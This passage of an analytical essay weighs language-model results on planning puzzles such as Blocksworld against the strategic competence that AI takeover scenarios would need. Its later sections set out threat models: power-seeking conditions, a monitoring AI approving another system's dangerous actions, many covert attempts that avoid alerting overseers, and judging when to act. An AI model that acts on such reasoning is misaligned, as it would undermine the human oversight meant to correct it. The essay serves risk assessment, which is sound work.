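The totals also combine results that vary widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner but only 16 of 45 in Rovers. GPT-5's results had a similar pattern. In the first version of the study, LAMA did better than GPT-5 in five domains and worse in two.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
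| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 |

Spanner shows how one domain can favour one kind of system. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, and each spanner works only once. A simple rule, picking up every spanner before walking on, solves every task. LAMA estimates its distance from the goal partly by ignoring the facts that actions make false. Under this simplification the worker never leaves a place behind, so the estimate barely reflects that a spanner the worker walks past is lost for good. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it found or knew the rule and could apply it to as many as 474 spanners. The score is weaker evidence that GPT-5 searches better than LAMA, because a system that has the rule hardly needs to search.

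Rovers requires a planner to keep track of which rover has which equipment and where each one can travel. Plan length alone does not explain the models' poor results there. Some of LAMA's plans for Rovers are very long, but its longest plan in Miconic, the lift domain, was longer, and GPT-5 solved 35 Miconic tasks.

The models in the first version of the study produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. A model that chose each action correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. These models must therefore track the state very reliably, at least on some tasks.

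### Recognition and recipes

Newly generated tasks prevent a model from copying a whole plan, but it may still know the domain. The prompt for the original Blocksworld tasks gives the domain's name. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues report in *ALPSBench* that researchers have reused the competition domains so often that chatbots now commonly reproduce the full rules of Blocksworld without being given them. Even if the names were random, a model could recognize Blocksworld from the structure of its four actions (picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking).

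Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight domains in its written reasoning, despite their random names. They point out that the model's losses were also small in the four domains it did not recognise. After the renaming, it solved a net seven fewer tasks in the recognised domains and seven fewer in the rest. If success on renamed tasks depended mainly on recognising the domain, the losses should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains.

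That is good evidence against the strongest version of the retrieval explanation, but the two groups of domains may differ in difficulty, and gains and losses can cancel out in the net figures. A model may also recognise a domain without mentioning it. Bohnet and colleagues point out that Google's public interface provides only a high-level summary of its models' reasoning.

A stricter test would use domains that are new in structure as well as in name. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) introduces two such domains, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and one about placing hospital patients in beds. It tests four older models that were not trained to reason at length, including GPT-4o, on these and three standard domains. The new domains were not systematically harder for the models than the standard ones.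 That counts against the idea that even these models succeeded only on puzzles they already knew, but each domain had just ten tasks, and no task in the new domains needed more than 11 actions.

A result still has value when the model used a known method. Clearing and rebuilding every tower in a large Blocksworld task takes hundreds of correct actions, and people also solve many practical problems with known methods. How the model got its method matters when a problem has no familiar one. A model that worked out its method from the rules may be able to do the same for a new set of rules, but if it learned the method from its training text, its success in known domains is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

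Kambhampati argued in his column that training a model further on planning problems and their solutions could raise its score by turning planning into retrieval. Someone who holds that view today could argue that reasoning models have learned procedures instead of whole plans. The results on renamed tasks do not rule this out. But they show that the procedures, wherever they come from, work on new tasks with unfamiliar symbols, which the original retrieval explanation would not have led us to expect.

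The best recent models therefore plan inside these puzzles, if planning means producing a valid sequence of actions from the stated rules. There is much less evidence that they search among alternatives when no set procedure solves the puzzle.

### How often the plans are optimal

Shortest plans could provide some of that evidence, since finding them often requires comparing alternatives. Bohnet and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks with known shortest plans. Their detailed results support a narrower claim than the one in their abstract, where they write that language models track the theoretical limits of optimality with "near-perfect precision".

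| Task set | What increases | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Tower height, number of towers and number of targets | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| High Towers | Tower height | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of targets, one in each tower | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of targets, two in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Across the four sets, Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan for 61 of 174 tasks (35%) and a shortest plan for 43 (25%). The claim of near-perfect precision fits the first two sets if it refers only to solved tasks, because every valid plan there was a shortest one. It does not fit Harvest, where one plan took 456 actions when 268 were enough, an optimality gap of 0.70.

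The paper also reports the model's success rate inconsistently. Its main text gives about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the counts in its appendix are 14 of 43 (33%) and 18 of 50 (36%). The main text's rates of optimal plans, 21% for Harvest and 10% for the interleaved version, match the appendix.

The success rates are low partly because the tasks are designed to keep growing until the model fails. The tallest towers have almost 1,000 blocks, and a set with fewer enormous tasks would have produced a higher percentage. LAMA solved fewer tasks than Gemini 3 Pro in every set, but it had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system plans better.

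The decline from Harvest to Interleaved Harvest is more informative than either rate alone. The clear-then-build method is no longer best in the interleaved version, because a planner can save actions by moving some targets straight onto the goal tower while still clearing others. Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans about as often as before, but they were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the best strategy for the simpler tasks and used a less efficient one when the targets interfered with each other. This is what one would expect from a system that applies a good method and only sometimes adapts it.

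The amount of reasoning supports the same interpretation. On successful tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. A system that explored many alternatives would usually need more work per step as the tasks grew. The researchers see the steady rate as a sign that the model simulates the plan one step at a time. They prefer this explanation to the idea that it holds a kind of spatial map of the towers, but they add in a footnote that they cannot rule out the repeated use of a pattern.

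They also disguised the tasks more thoroughly than random names do, by rewriting each one as a problem about detaching and attaching nodes in a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. In this form, Gemini 3 Pro found 14 shortest plans in the Grand Challenge and 14 in High Towers, about as many as before, but only five in Harvest. It found shortest plans for some tasks it had failed in the Blocksworld version. This is further evidence that the model does not need the familiar story about blocks. However, the tasks kept the structure of Blocksworld, so the same recipe still worked.

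### Failures at large sizes

Language models may score low on the biggest tasks more because they reach a limit on how much they can write than because they lack a method for solving them. At 47 tokens per step, a 1,000-step plan takes about 47,000 tokens of reasoning before the model writes out the plan. Bohnet and colleagues found that failures clustered among the longest stretches of reasoning, and they suspect the model was reaching a limit. Goebel and Zips recorded failures in which two Gemini models produced no plan because their maximum output was too short. Corrêa and colleagues left the limit at each provider's default, so some differences between models in their study may be due to different limits.

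Length limits do not fully explain the form of the failures. For a Harvest task whose shortest plan has 1,614 actions, Gemini 3 Pro returned a plan with 16. A conventional planner that runs out of time reports that it found no plan, but the model gave a confident answer that could not work. Anyone relying on that answer would have needed VAL to detect the error.

### Impossible tasks and unwritten rules

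Tasks with no solution also test planning, because a system that examines its options can discover that none of them works, while one that continues familiar patterns will tend to produce a plan anyway. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their 50, such as building a circular tower in which every block rests on another. The models could answer that a task was unsolvable, but they did so correctly in just 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

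These were older models, and reasoning models may do better. The study cites a result in which o1-preview, an early version of o1, recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks. That is higher than 8.9%, but the two figures come from different tests. Standard coverage scores don't measure this weakness because the competition tasks have solutions.

The same experiment compared planning in advance with acting step by step. GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks when it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a complete plan. It solved at most 16 when it acted through a set of tools that let it inspect the state at any time. Acting step by step was no harder in principle, because an agent could have requested the full description, made the same plan and carried it out. But across all four models, the agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Most of their failures occurred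 when they tried an impossible action, which ended the attempt. In both settings, errors in tracking the state, more than an inability to see what the goal required, caused most of the failures.

*ALPSBench* measures a different skill from the one behind the high scores of 2025 and 2026, so its low scores don't contradict them. Tantakoun and colleagues gave nine models descriptions of 24 new domains and asked them to write the actions in PDDL. For 16 of the domains, the researchers checked whether plans made with the model's rules also worked under the correct rules, and vice versa. GPT-5 mini did best, with five matches out of 16.

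The models usually wrote rules that a planner could run. In a separate assessment of the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was that the rules allowed too much, often because a precondition was missing. A planner using such rules can find a plan that looks valid but fails when carried out. The models were also worse at noticing a missing condition than one that did not belong.

This time, the names of actions helped the models. Models that saw only the name and parameters of each action did about as well as models that also had a one-line description. They could predict much of what an action called "light fire" requires from general knowledge about fires. That knowledge is useful for describing ordinary situations, but it can't reveal a rule that differs from what people would expect. The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues and by Bohnet and colleagues supplied every rule in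 advance, so a model could score well without having to discover any rules.

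## What takeover scenarios require of a planner

A system trying to take over would not have the complete description of its situation that most planning tests provide. Writers on AI risk have defined the ability it would need in several overlapping ways.

### Definitions in the takeover literature

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. He focused on systems with three properties:

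- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** The system uses models of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

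Carlsmith's examples of agentic planning are ordinary, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The system doesn't need long-term goals. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves. It plans well against expert opponents, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board and not power in the outside world. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans.

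A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it chooses its output to promote some objective.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing" among six "superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes it as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Bostrom defined the superpowers relative to other agents, so how well a system must strategize depends on its opposition. He also thought that a system could use one skill to build others. For example, a system good at AI research might give itself social skills, and presumably it could improve poor planning the same way.

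Baum based his six capabilities on Bostrom's list. He defined strategizing as the ability to formulate plans for distant goals, even in complex environments with intelligent opposition. It includes the system's awareness of its own and other actors' capabilities. This definition is more demanding than Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning because it involves opponents, but it covers only formulating plans, not carrying them out.

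The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "agentic capabilities" for the abilities to work without supervision, make and carry out plans, delegate tasks, use many kinds of tools, and reach short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles. It lists predicting people's beliefs and motives, deception, and persuasion separately. A test of agentic capabilities in this sense could therefore miss part of what Baum means by strategizing.

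None of these definitions includes a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities a loss of control would require, and at what level. Carlsmith leaned towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and doubted that any capability threshold is both. He also thought that unclear concepts in this area were among the most likely reasons that arguments like his would mislead.

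Direct evidence about the ability is also weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, including agency, which they divided into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and applied outside the experiment. They judged agency "weakly plausible", a label that means some evidence supports it but has significant flaws, and that is not an estimate of probability.

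No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the experiment, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Researchers therefore have little independent evidence about strategic competence to compare with puzzle scores.

### The components of strategic competence

The literature has no standard list of the skills that make up strategic competence, but the definitions suggest at least eight. The table illustrates them with a bakery owner who wants to "do well" in a new city.

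| Component | What it involves | The bakery owner |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a vague aim into subgoals | Deciding what would count as success and what has to happen first | She aims for three shops that break even within two years |
| Building a model of the situation | Working out which facts matter and how they affect each other | She concludes that rent and commuter traffic matter more than the price of flour |
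| Gathering information | Finding out what the model lacks, if the answer is worth the cost | She runs a market stall for a month before signing a lease |
| Anticipating others | Predicting how people with their own aims will respond | She expects the largest local chain to cut its prices when she opens |
| Recovering from failure | Noticing that a plan has gone wrong and repairing or replacing it | Her first shop loses money, so she turns it into a kitchen that supplies cafés |
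| Acquiring resources | Getting money, skills or permissions that make later plans possible | She arranges a loan and trains two managers before she needs them |
| Coordinating many agents | Dividing up work and keeping the parts consistent | She gets the builders, suppliers and new staff ready for the same week |
| Judging when not to act | Recognising that waiting or giving up is better than any available move | She turns down a good site because one slow winter there could bankrupt her |

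The first component, choosing a target, affects all the others. The owner needs a specific target, such as opening three shops, because "do well" is too vague for her to know when she has succeeded. If that target is wrong, even a perfect plan for reaching it won't help her.

The components also interfere with each other. By running the market stall, the owner learns what customers want, but she also reveals her interest in the city to her competitors. An AI system that probed a company's security to learn about it would face the same trade-off, because the probing could alert the company.

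Acquiring resources is partly a separate skill from planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists earning or seizing money and computing power separately from autonomous action and planning. A system may be good at obtaining money without knowing what to do with it. The strategic part is judging which resources will matter later and whether getting them now would alarm anyone.

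Strength in one component of strategic competence can make up for weakness in another. A rich company can survive bad forecasts, and a manager who recovers quickly from mistakes needs less foresight. So one weak component doesn't show that a system is a poor strategist overall. But compensating for a weakness is harder in a secret takeover attempt. If the first serious mistake would lead people to shut the system down, skill at recovery helps little, and the system has to anticipate their responses correctly from the start.

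### Ability, motivation and opportunity

A capable strategist may still have no reason to seize power, or no chance to. Carlsmith separated capability from motive and opportunity in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a post about when an AI system would rationally try to take over. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith revised the framework and grouped its conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

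The system has to meet four agency conditions. It has to be able to search for plans, choose between them and execute them. Its behaviour in the case at hand has to come from such planning. It has to be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then stops going. Its search also has to include plans for gaining power.

The motivation conditions require the system to evaluate plans at least partly by their outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for the system to gain and use power. A system that evaluates plans only by whether they finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for a month-long scheme to get more computing power.

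The incentive condition requires seeking power to be better, by the system's own criteria, than the best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee considering whether to hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money in those circumstances, objects to lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

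Carlsmith uses words and diagrams, but a simplified version of the comparison fits in one line. The employee should steal if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is her probability of success, A is the value of the money to her, I is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, F is the cost of failure, and S is the value of keeping her job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 70, I is 20, F is 80 and S is 10. At p = 0.5 the left side is −15, so she stays honest. If she were a better hacker, with p = 0.8, it would be 24, and stealing would be the better option. The two sides are equal at a p of about 0.69.

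Of these conditions, a planning test directly concerns only the ability to find and choose plans. It doesn't measure what the system values or whether planning drives its behaviour when nobody has asked for a plan. But ability can change incentives by raising p, as it did for the hacker. Carlsmith also describes the worry that a very capable system could find a route to power that technically respects its inhibitions, for example by deceiving people in ways that don't meet its own definition of lying.

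The framework assumes that the system judges its chances fairly well. A system that overestimates p might attempt a takeover that a better strategist would reject. Poor judgement could therefore make an attempt more likely but success less likely.

Opportunity depends largely on where people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. A model that answers customers' questions has far less opportunity to copy itself than the same model with access to cloud computing, even though both plan equally well.

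### Rapid takeover by one system

In the first of Baum's two classes of scenario, a single AI system quickly gains massive capabilities, perhaps by improving its own code or seizing computing power. It then defeats everyone who tries to constrain it and suppresses any rival AI systems. This system needs most of the eight components and has to use them against people trying to stop it.

The smaller an AI's advantage over its opponents, the more a successful takeover depends on strategy. Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments assume a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination, and often also assume that takeover would be easy and possible by many routes. A system in that position hardly needs to consider failure, so judging when not to act matters little. But a system only slightly stronger than its opponents has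 to judge when to act, and a wrong guess could end the attempt.

Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent system to face many somewhat weaker AI systems, some already working on security and oversight, as well as powerful competitors at other companies. Strategic skill that would be sufficient against today's defences might not be enough against this opposition.

The weaker systems could also join in. In what Carlsmith calls coordinated power-seeking, an AI system might knowingly approve the dangerous actions of another system it is supposed to monitor. Each system then needs less ability, but the systems have to be able to coordinate, and each needs a reason to take part. If their goals differ, they also have to share what they gain.

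Humans could lose control to AI systems that seek power separately, without a joint plan. For example, one company's system might go rogue, and people might turn to another company's system for help, only for that one to go rogue independently. This requires several systems to fail within a limited period, because otherwise people have time to correct the first failure before the next one happens.

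### Gradual loss of control through many systems

Baum's second class of scenario is the gradual handover of the economy to many AI systems. It starts with useful automation and ends with people dependent on systems that no longer need human help. In his example with language models, human oversight eventually lapses and the systems become increasingly erratic. None of them needs a plan to gain control for this to happen.

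In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) doubted that a catastrophe would involve a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first part of his two-part alternative, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, a hospital system rewarded for short waiting lists might remove patients from the lists without treating them. If this kind of thing happened across thousands of institutions, people could lose control over what matters even though no system aimed for that result.

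In the second part, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns could come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. They can spread through selection without foresight, as weeds do, although a sufficiently capable system might also plan its own expansion.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepted that an AI system might scheme to outmanoeuvre people. He thought the most likely scenarios involved a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

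In gradual scenarios, the components of strategy are spread across many firms and systems. One system may plan only deliveries and another only trades, while people voluntarily supply the resources and connect the systems. A low planning score is therefore weaker evidence against gradual loss of control than against a rapid takeover by one system.

The scores are still relevant, because people are more likely to hand over work to systems that do it well. Baum describes a 2021 proposal by Andrew Critch in which AI systems with advanced planning and language abilities first help develop economically productive AI, which then leads to a gradual takeover. Better planning could therefore speed up a gradual loss of control by making delegation more attractive, even if no system ever planned to gain power. The relevant skill in this case is planning ordinary commercial work, which is much easier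 to test than planning a takeover.

Most lists of dangerous capabilities concern active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI systems too heavily. Its list of capabilities concerns the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues exclude the passive kind from their review. A system could lack several of the listed capabilities and still contribute to a gradual loss of control.

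### Many attempts in place of one plan

Some commentators doubt that even a deliberate takeover would need a grand plan. Human organisations need a simple strategy, such as an invasion of northern France, because thousands of people have to coordinate around it. An AI system with far more working memory might pursue a thousand schemes at once, with separate ones for each country or institution, and abandon those that failed. Supporters of this view compare it to the way chess programs seem to switch lines of attack between moves. The comparison is limited, because a chess program sees the whole board and its opponent can't end the game over a suspicious move.

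A calculation with invented numbers shows why that difference matters. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Suppose the attempts happen one after another, each also has a 1% chance of alerting people, and an alert ends the campaign. The system then succeeds only if an attempt works before the first alert, which has a probability of about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 9%, however many attempts it is willing to make. Making many attempts reduces the need for any single plan to be good, but the system still has to judge which attempts are too risky and keep one failure from exposing the rest.

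Others reply that the first AI agents able to pose a threat might be unusually bad at planning. They might need a lot of resources to produce good plans, plan less than a human would, and recover poorly when something went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gave this some support, finding that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. It also noted that the tasks they could handle were rapidly getting longer, so the finding may not hold for later systems.

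Poor recovery matters less if every attempt is short and the system can start another, and more if the attempts have to build on each other. A stolen password, for instance, is useful only if the system can work out what to do with it, and change course if someone resets it.

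## Where the puzzle and the scenario differ

A Blocksworld task description contains every relevant fact, whereas a system that steals a password has to find out what the password opens and whether anyone has noticed the theft. The puzzle is stricter in other ways, because one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid and the model usually can't try an action before it answers.

The table compares the standard form of the puzzle with a deliberate takeover attempt. The last column shows whether each feature makes the puzzle easier or harder than the scenario.

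| Feature | Puzzle | Takeover scenario | The puzzle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An exact list of facts | A broad aim that the planner has to turn into targets | Easier |
| Model of the world | The task description contains every object, action and rule | The planner has to build a model, which may be wrong | Easier |
| Observability | The planner knows the whole state | Much is unknown, and opponents hide some of it | Easier |
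| Effects of actions | Certain | Uncertain and sometimes delayed | Easier |
| Other agents | None | People and AI systems that may resist, compete or help | Mostly easier |
| Feedback | Usually none before marking | Many actions have visible results | Harder |
| Tools | Usually none | Software, search engines, other AI systems | Harder |
| Form of the answer | Exact actions, sometimes with meaningless names | Anything that works, in familiar terms | Harder |
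| Tolerance for error | One impossible action fails the plan, with no further consequences | The planner can repair many mistakes, but a few could end the attempt | Mixed |
| Scoring | A program checks validity and sometimes length | Success means lasting control, which nobody can test in advance | Mixed |

The given model supplies the rules and leaves out everything irrelevant, so the planner doesn't have to determine whether, for example, the colour of the table matters. Kambhampati (2024), in the slides for *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, pointed out that research on automated planning takes this knowledge for granted and concentrates on generating and checking plans. A complete model of the problem therefore saves a language model work, but it also makes the language model's general knowledge, which Kambhampati considered its strength, less useful.

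The puzzle is easier because blocks stay where the planner puts them, while in a takeover scenario security staff change passwords and look for intruders. But other agents can also make a real project easier, since a system can ask or pay someone to do what it can't do itself.

Without feedback, a model has to predict the result of every action, including ones a person would just try, such as turning a handle to see whether a door is locked. Real feedback can be hard to interpret, though. A job applicant who gets no reply doesn't know whether the company lost her letter, ignored it or is still discussing it.

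In the puzzle, the model loses only its score on that task when it makes a mistake. In a real project, the consequences depend on the kind of mistake. A wrong delivery address causes a day's delay, while a forged signature that someone notices could end the project. A system that makes many small mistakes but few serious ones might do badly at the puzzle and well in a real project, and the reverse is also possible.

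These differences don't cancel out. The puzzle is easier than the scenario in five ways, which limits what a success shows, and harder in three, which limits what a failure shows.

### A shortest plan that is the wrong choice

Scoring can also favour the wrong behaviour. Rewarding only a shortest plan makes sense when actions always work. Suppose instead that each action in the six-action plan for the Sussman anomaly silently fails 10% of the time and leaves the blocks as they were. No shorter plan exists, so all six actions have to work. A robot that carries out the plan blindly succeeds with probability

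0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

A second robot looks at the blocks after each attempt and repeats the action until it has worked. Each action takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and each attempt comes with one look, so the expected number of steps is

6 × (1/0.9) × 2 ≈ 13.3

If there is no limit on attempts, this robot succeeds almost surely. But its optimality gap is (13.3 − 6)/6, or about 1.22, so it takes 122% more steps than the shortest plan. The blind robot has a gap of 0, so a researcher who ranked the two by length would put it first, even though it fails almost half the time.

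The size of the penalty depends on whether each look counts as a step. If looks didn't count, the careful robot would average 6.7 steps and its penalty would be 11%, but it would still rank second.

A robot that can't see whether an action worked could try every action twice. That takes 12 steps and succeeds with probability 0.99^6, or about 0.94, as long as repeating a successful action does no harm. VAL, the usual plan checker, would reject this plan at the second step, because the hand would already be holding C.

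Checking isn't always worth the effort. If reaching the goal is worth V steps of work, the blind plan has an expected value of 0.53V − 6 and the careful plan has V − 13.3. The careful plan is better when V is above about 16. Below that, the blind plan is better even though it often fails.

Scoring plans by length is reasonable in tests where actions never fail. But a system that finds the shortest plans in those tests would not necessarily choose the best plans where actions can fail.

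### Contingent planning

Researchers in automated planning have formal ways to describe unreliable actions. In contingent planning, also called conditional planning, a plan can contain branches and loops, such as "try to unstack C, and if it is still on A, try again". Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, counts a plan as a solution if it can still achieve the goal from every point in every possible execution. The careful robot's loop has no maximum length, but it meets this condition and reaches the goal with probability 1. The blind plan fails the condition because it can end with the blocks in the wrong place.

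If the planner can't see everything, it also has to keep track of what might be true. In Rintanen's version of the problem, a belief state is the set of all states the planner might be in. Suppose it knows that block A is under another block but not whether that block is B or C. Its belief state then contains every arrangement consistent with what it knows. An action changes each arrangement, and an observation removes the ones that don't match what the planner sees.

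The number of belief states grows much faster than the number of states. The 13 arrangements of three blocks give 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 possible belief states, and the 501 arrangements of five blocks give more than 10^150. Partial observability therefore adds many possibilities to even a tiny puzzle, though a planner doesn't have to examine them all.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

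A set treats likely and unlikely possibilities alike. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds probabilities. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied this model from operations research to choosing the best actions in such settings. It has seven elements, which *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) uses to describe planning by language models:

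- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions
- Z, the set of possible observations
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o after action a has led to s′
- R, the reward for each action in each state
- γ, a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight

The belief state b is now a probability for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

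b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor O gives more weight to states that fit the observation. Dividing by P, the overall probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Take a robot that has just tried to pick up a block, with a 90% chance of success. Its camera shows "holding" in 95% of cases when the robot is holding the block and, by mistake, in 10% of cases when it is not. These numbers are invented. If the camera now shows "not holding", the probability that the robot has the block anyway is

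(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045/0.135 ≈ 0.33

The attempt was so likely to succeed that, even after one reading indicates failure, there is still a one-in-three chance that it succeeded. If a second, independent reading also indicates failure, that chance falls to about 3%. Whether the second reading is worthwhile depends on the resources it requires and how much damage the robot would do by acting on a wrong belief.

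A POMDP planner can compare these costs because it scores an action by what it reveals as well as what it changes. The bakery owner's month at a market stall would be a good action in a POMDP even if the stall lost money. The solution is therefore a rule that assigns an action to every belief, rather than a fixed list of steps.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), covers the classical goal as just one option, alongside goals that a plan can partly satisfy and goals with deadlines.

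### Opponents

*Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes the POMDP as possibly the most general representation for single-agent planning under uncertainty. The single-agent restriction matters a great deal for takeover scenarios. A POMDP can model other people as part of the environment, with a probability for each response, but this works badly when they change their behaviour based on what they expect the planner to do.

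The careful robot succeeds almost surely because its failures are random and it can keep retrying. If an opponent held block B down every time the robot reached for it, the robot could retry forever without success. It would need a different plan, perhaps one that drew the opponent away from B.

In game theory, each player has its own actions and payoffs, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. When players can also hide information, each one needs beliefs about what the others know and believe.

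Some benchmarks for language models use games. The survey by Li and colleagues describes AucArena, where models bid against each other in a series of open auctions. Each model has a fixed budget and must decide which items to let go so that it can afford better ones later. The models could follow simple bidding strategies but struggled to maximize their profit over the whole series. In GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games, results varied widely between games and changed significantly with the wording of the prompt. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

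GAMA-Bench also shows that strategic skill is harder to score when there are other players. In one game, each player chooses how much money to put into a common pot, which the game usually doubles and divides equally. The equilibrium is to contribute nothing, and models score higher the closer their contributions are to zero. But if ten players with $20 each contributed everything, each would get $40, while ten perfect scorers would keep their $20. A player who persuades the others to cooperate might therefore be a better strategist but receive a lower score.

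### How the difficulty grows

Rintanen proved the last missing result in a series on how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists. The plan must reach the goal with certainty in the first four rows of the table, but only with at least a given probability in the last row.

| Type of planning | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain effects, full observability | EXP-complete |
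| Uncertain effects or initial state, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain effects, partial observability | 2-EXP-complete |
| Partial observability with a required probability of success | Undecidable |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the class that it can solve with exponential memory. For 2-EXP, the time limit is an exponential of an exponential. For a problem of size 10, 2^10 is 1,024, but 2^(2^10) is a number with 309 digits. "Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every task, however long it runs. Limiting how long plans may run makes the undecidable problem decidable.

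Rintanen attributes the increases to uncertain effects, which force the plan to branch, and hidden facts, which force the planner to work with belief states. Branching resembles play against an opponent, because the plan needs a response to every outcome just as a player needs a response to every move. The original proof that planning with uncertain effects is so hard worked by translating a two-player game into a planning task.

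The table describes the worst case for a planner that must always be right, so it's a poor guide to how much harder the real world is for a language model. Kambhampati argued in his slides that uncertainty and hidden facts don't affect a language model's ability to guess, because it spends the same time on each word whatever the problem. That describes a model that answers at once, but reasoning models can write more before they answer a harder question, as Gemini 3 Pro did for longer plans. He was right that a guess comes without a guarantee, though people and machines often manage with plans that nobody could prove correct.

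### Blocksworld with failing actions

A few recent tests for language models relax one classical assumption at a time. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives every Blocksworld action a 20% chance of failing and leaving the state unchanged. The paper compares several ways of using the same language models, including ordinary step-by-step prompting and its own method, also called PlanU.

PlanU builds a tree of possible action sequences. It records a range of possible results for each action instead of a single average, and favours actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The "blind" column below is calculated as 0.8 to the power of the plan length, for a perfect plan that someone carries out once without checking.

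| Shortest plan | Tasks | Perfect plan, blind | GPT-4.1, step by step | GPT-4.1, PlanU | Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step | Gemini 2.5 Pro, PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 37 | 64% | 54% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| 4 actions | 76 | 41% | 38% | 82% | 40% | 81% |
| 6 actions | 145 | 26% | 22% | 65% | 23% | 66% |
| 8 actions | 143 | 17% | 6% | 39% | 6% | 38% |

With up to six actions, the step-by-step results were only slightly below the blind limit. If the models received no feedback in that condition, most of the failed plans in this range were sound and failed by chance. With eight actions, the results were well below the limit, so poor planning probably contributed to the failures too.

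The two models also got nearly identical results, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than GPT-4.1 on the much larger tasks of Corrêa and colleagues. In small tasks with unreliable actions, a better planner has little advantage when the method ignores failures.

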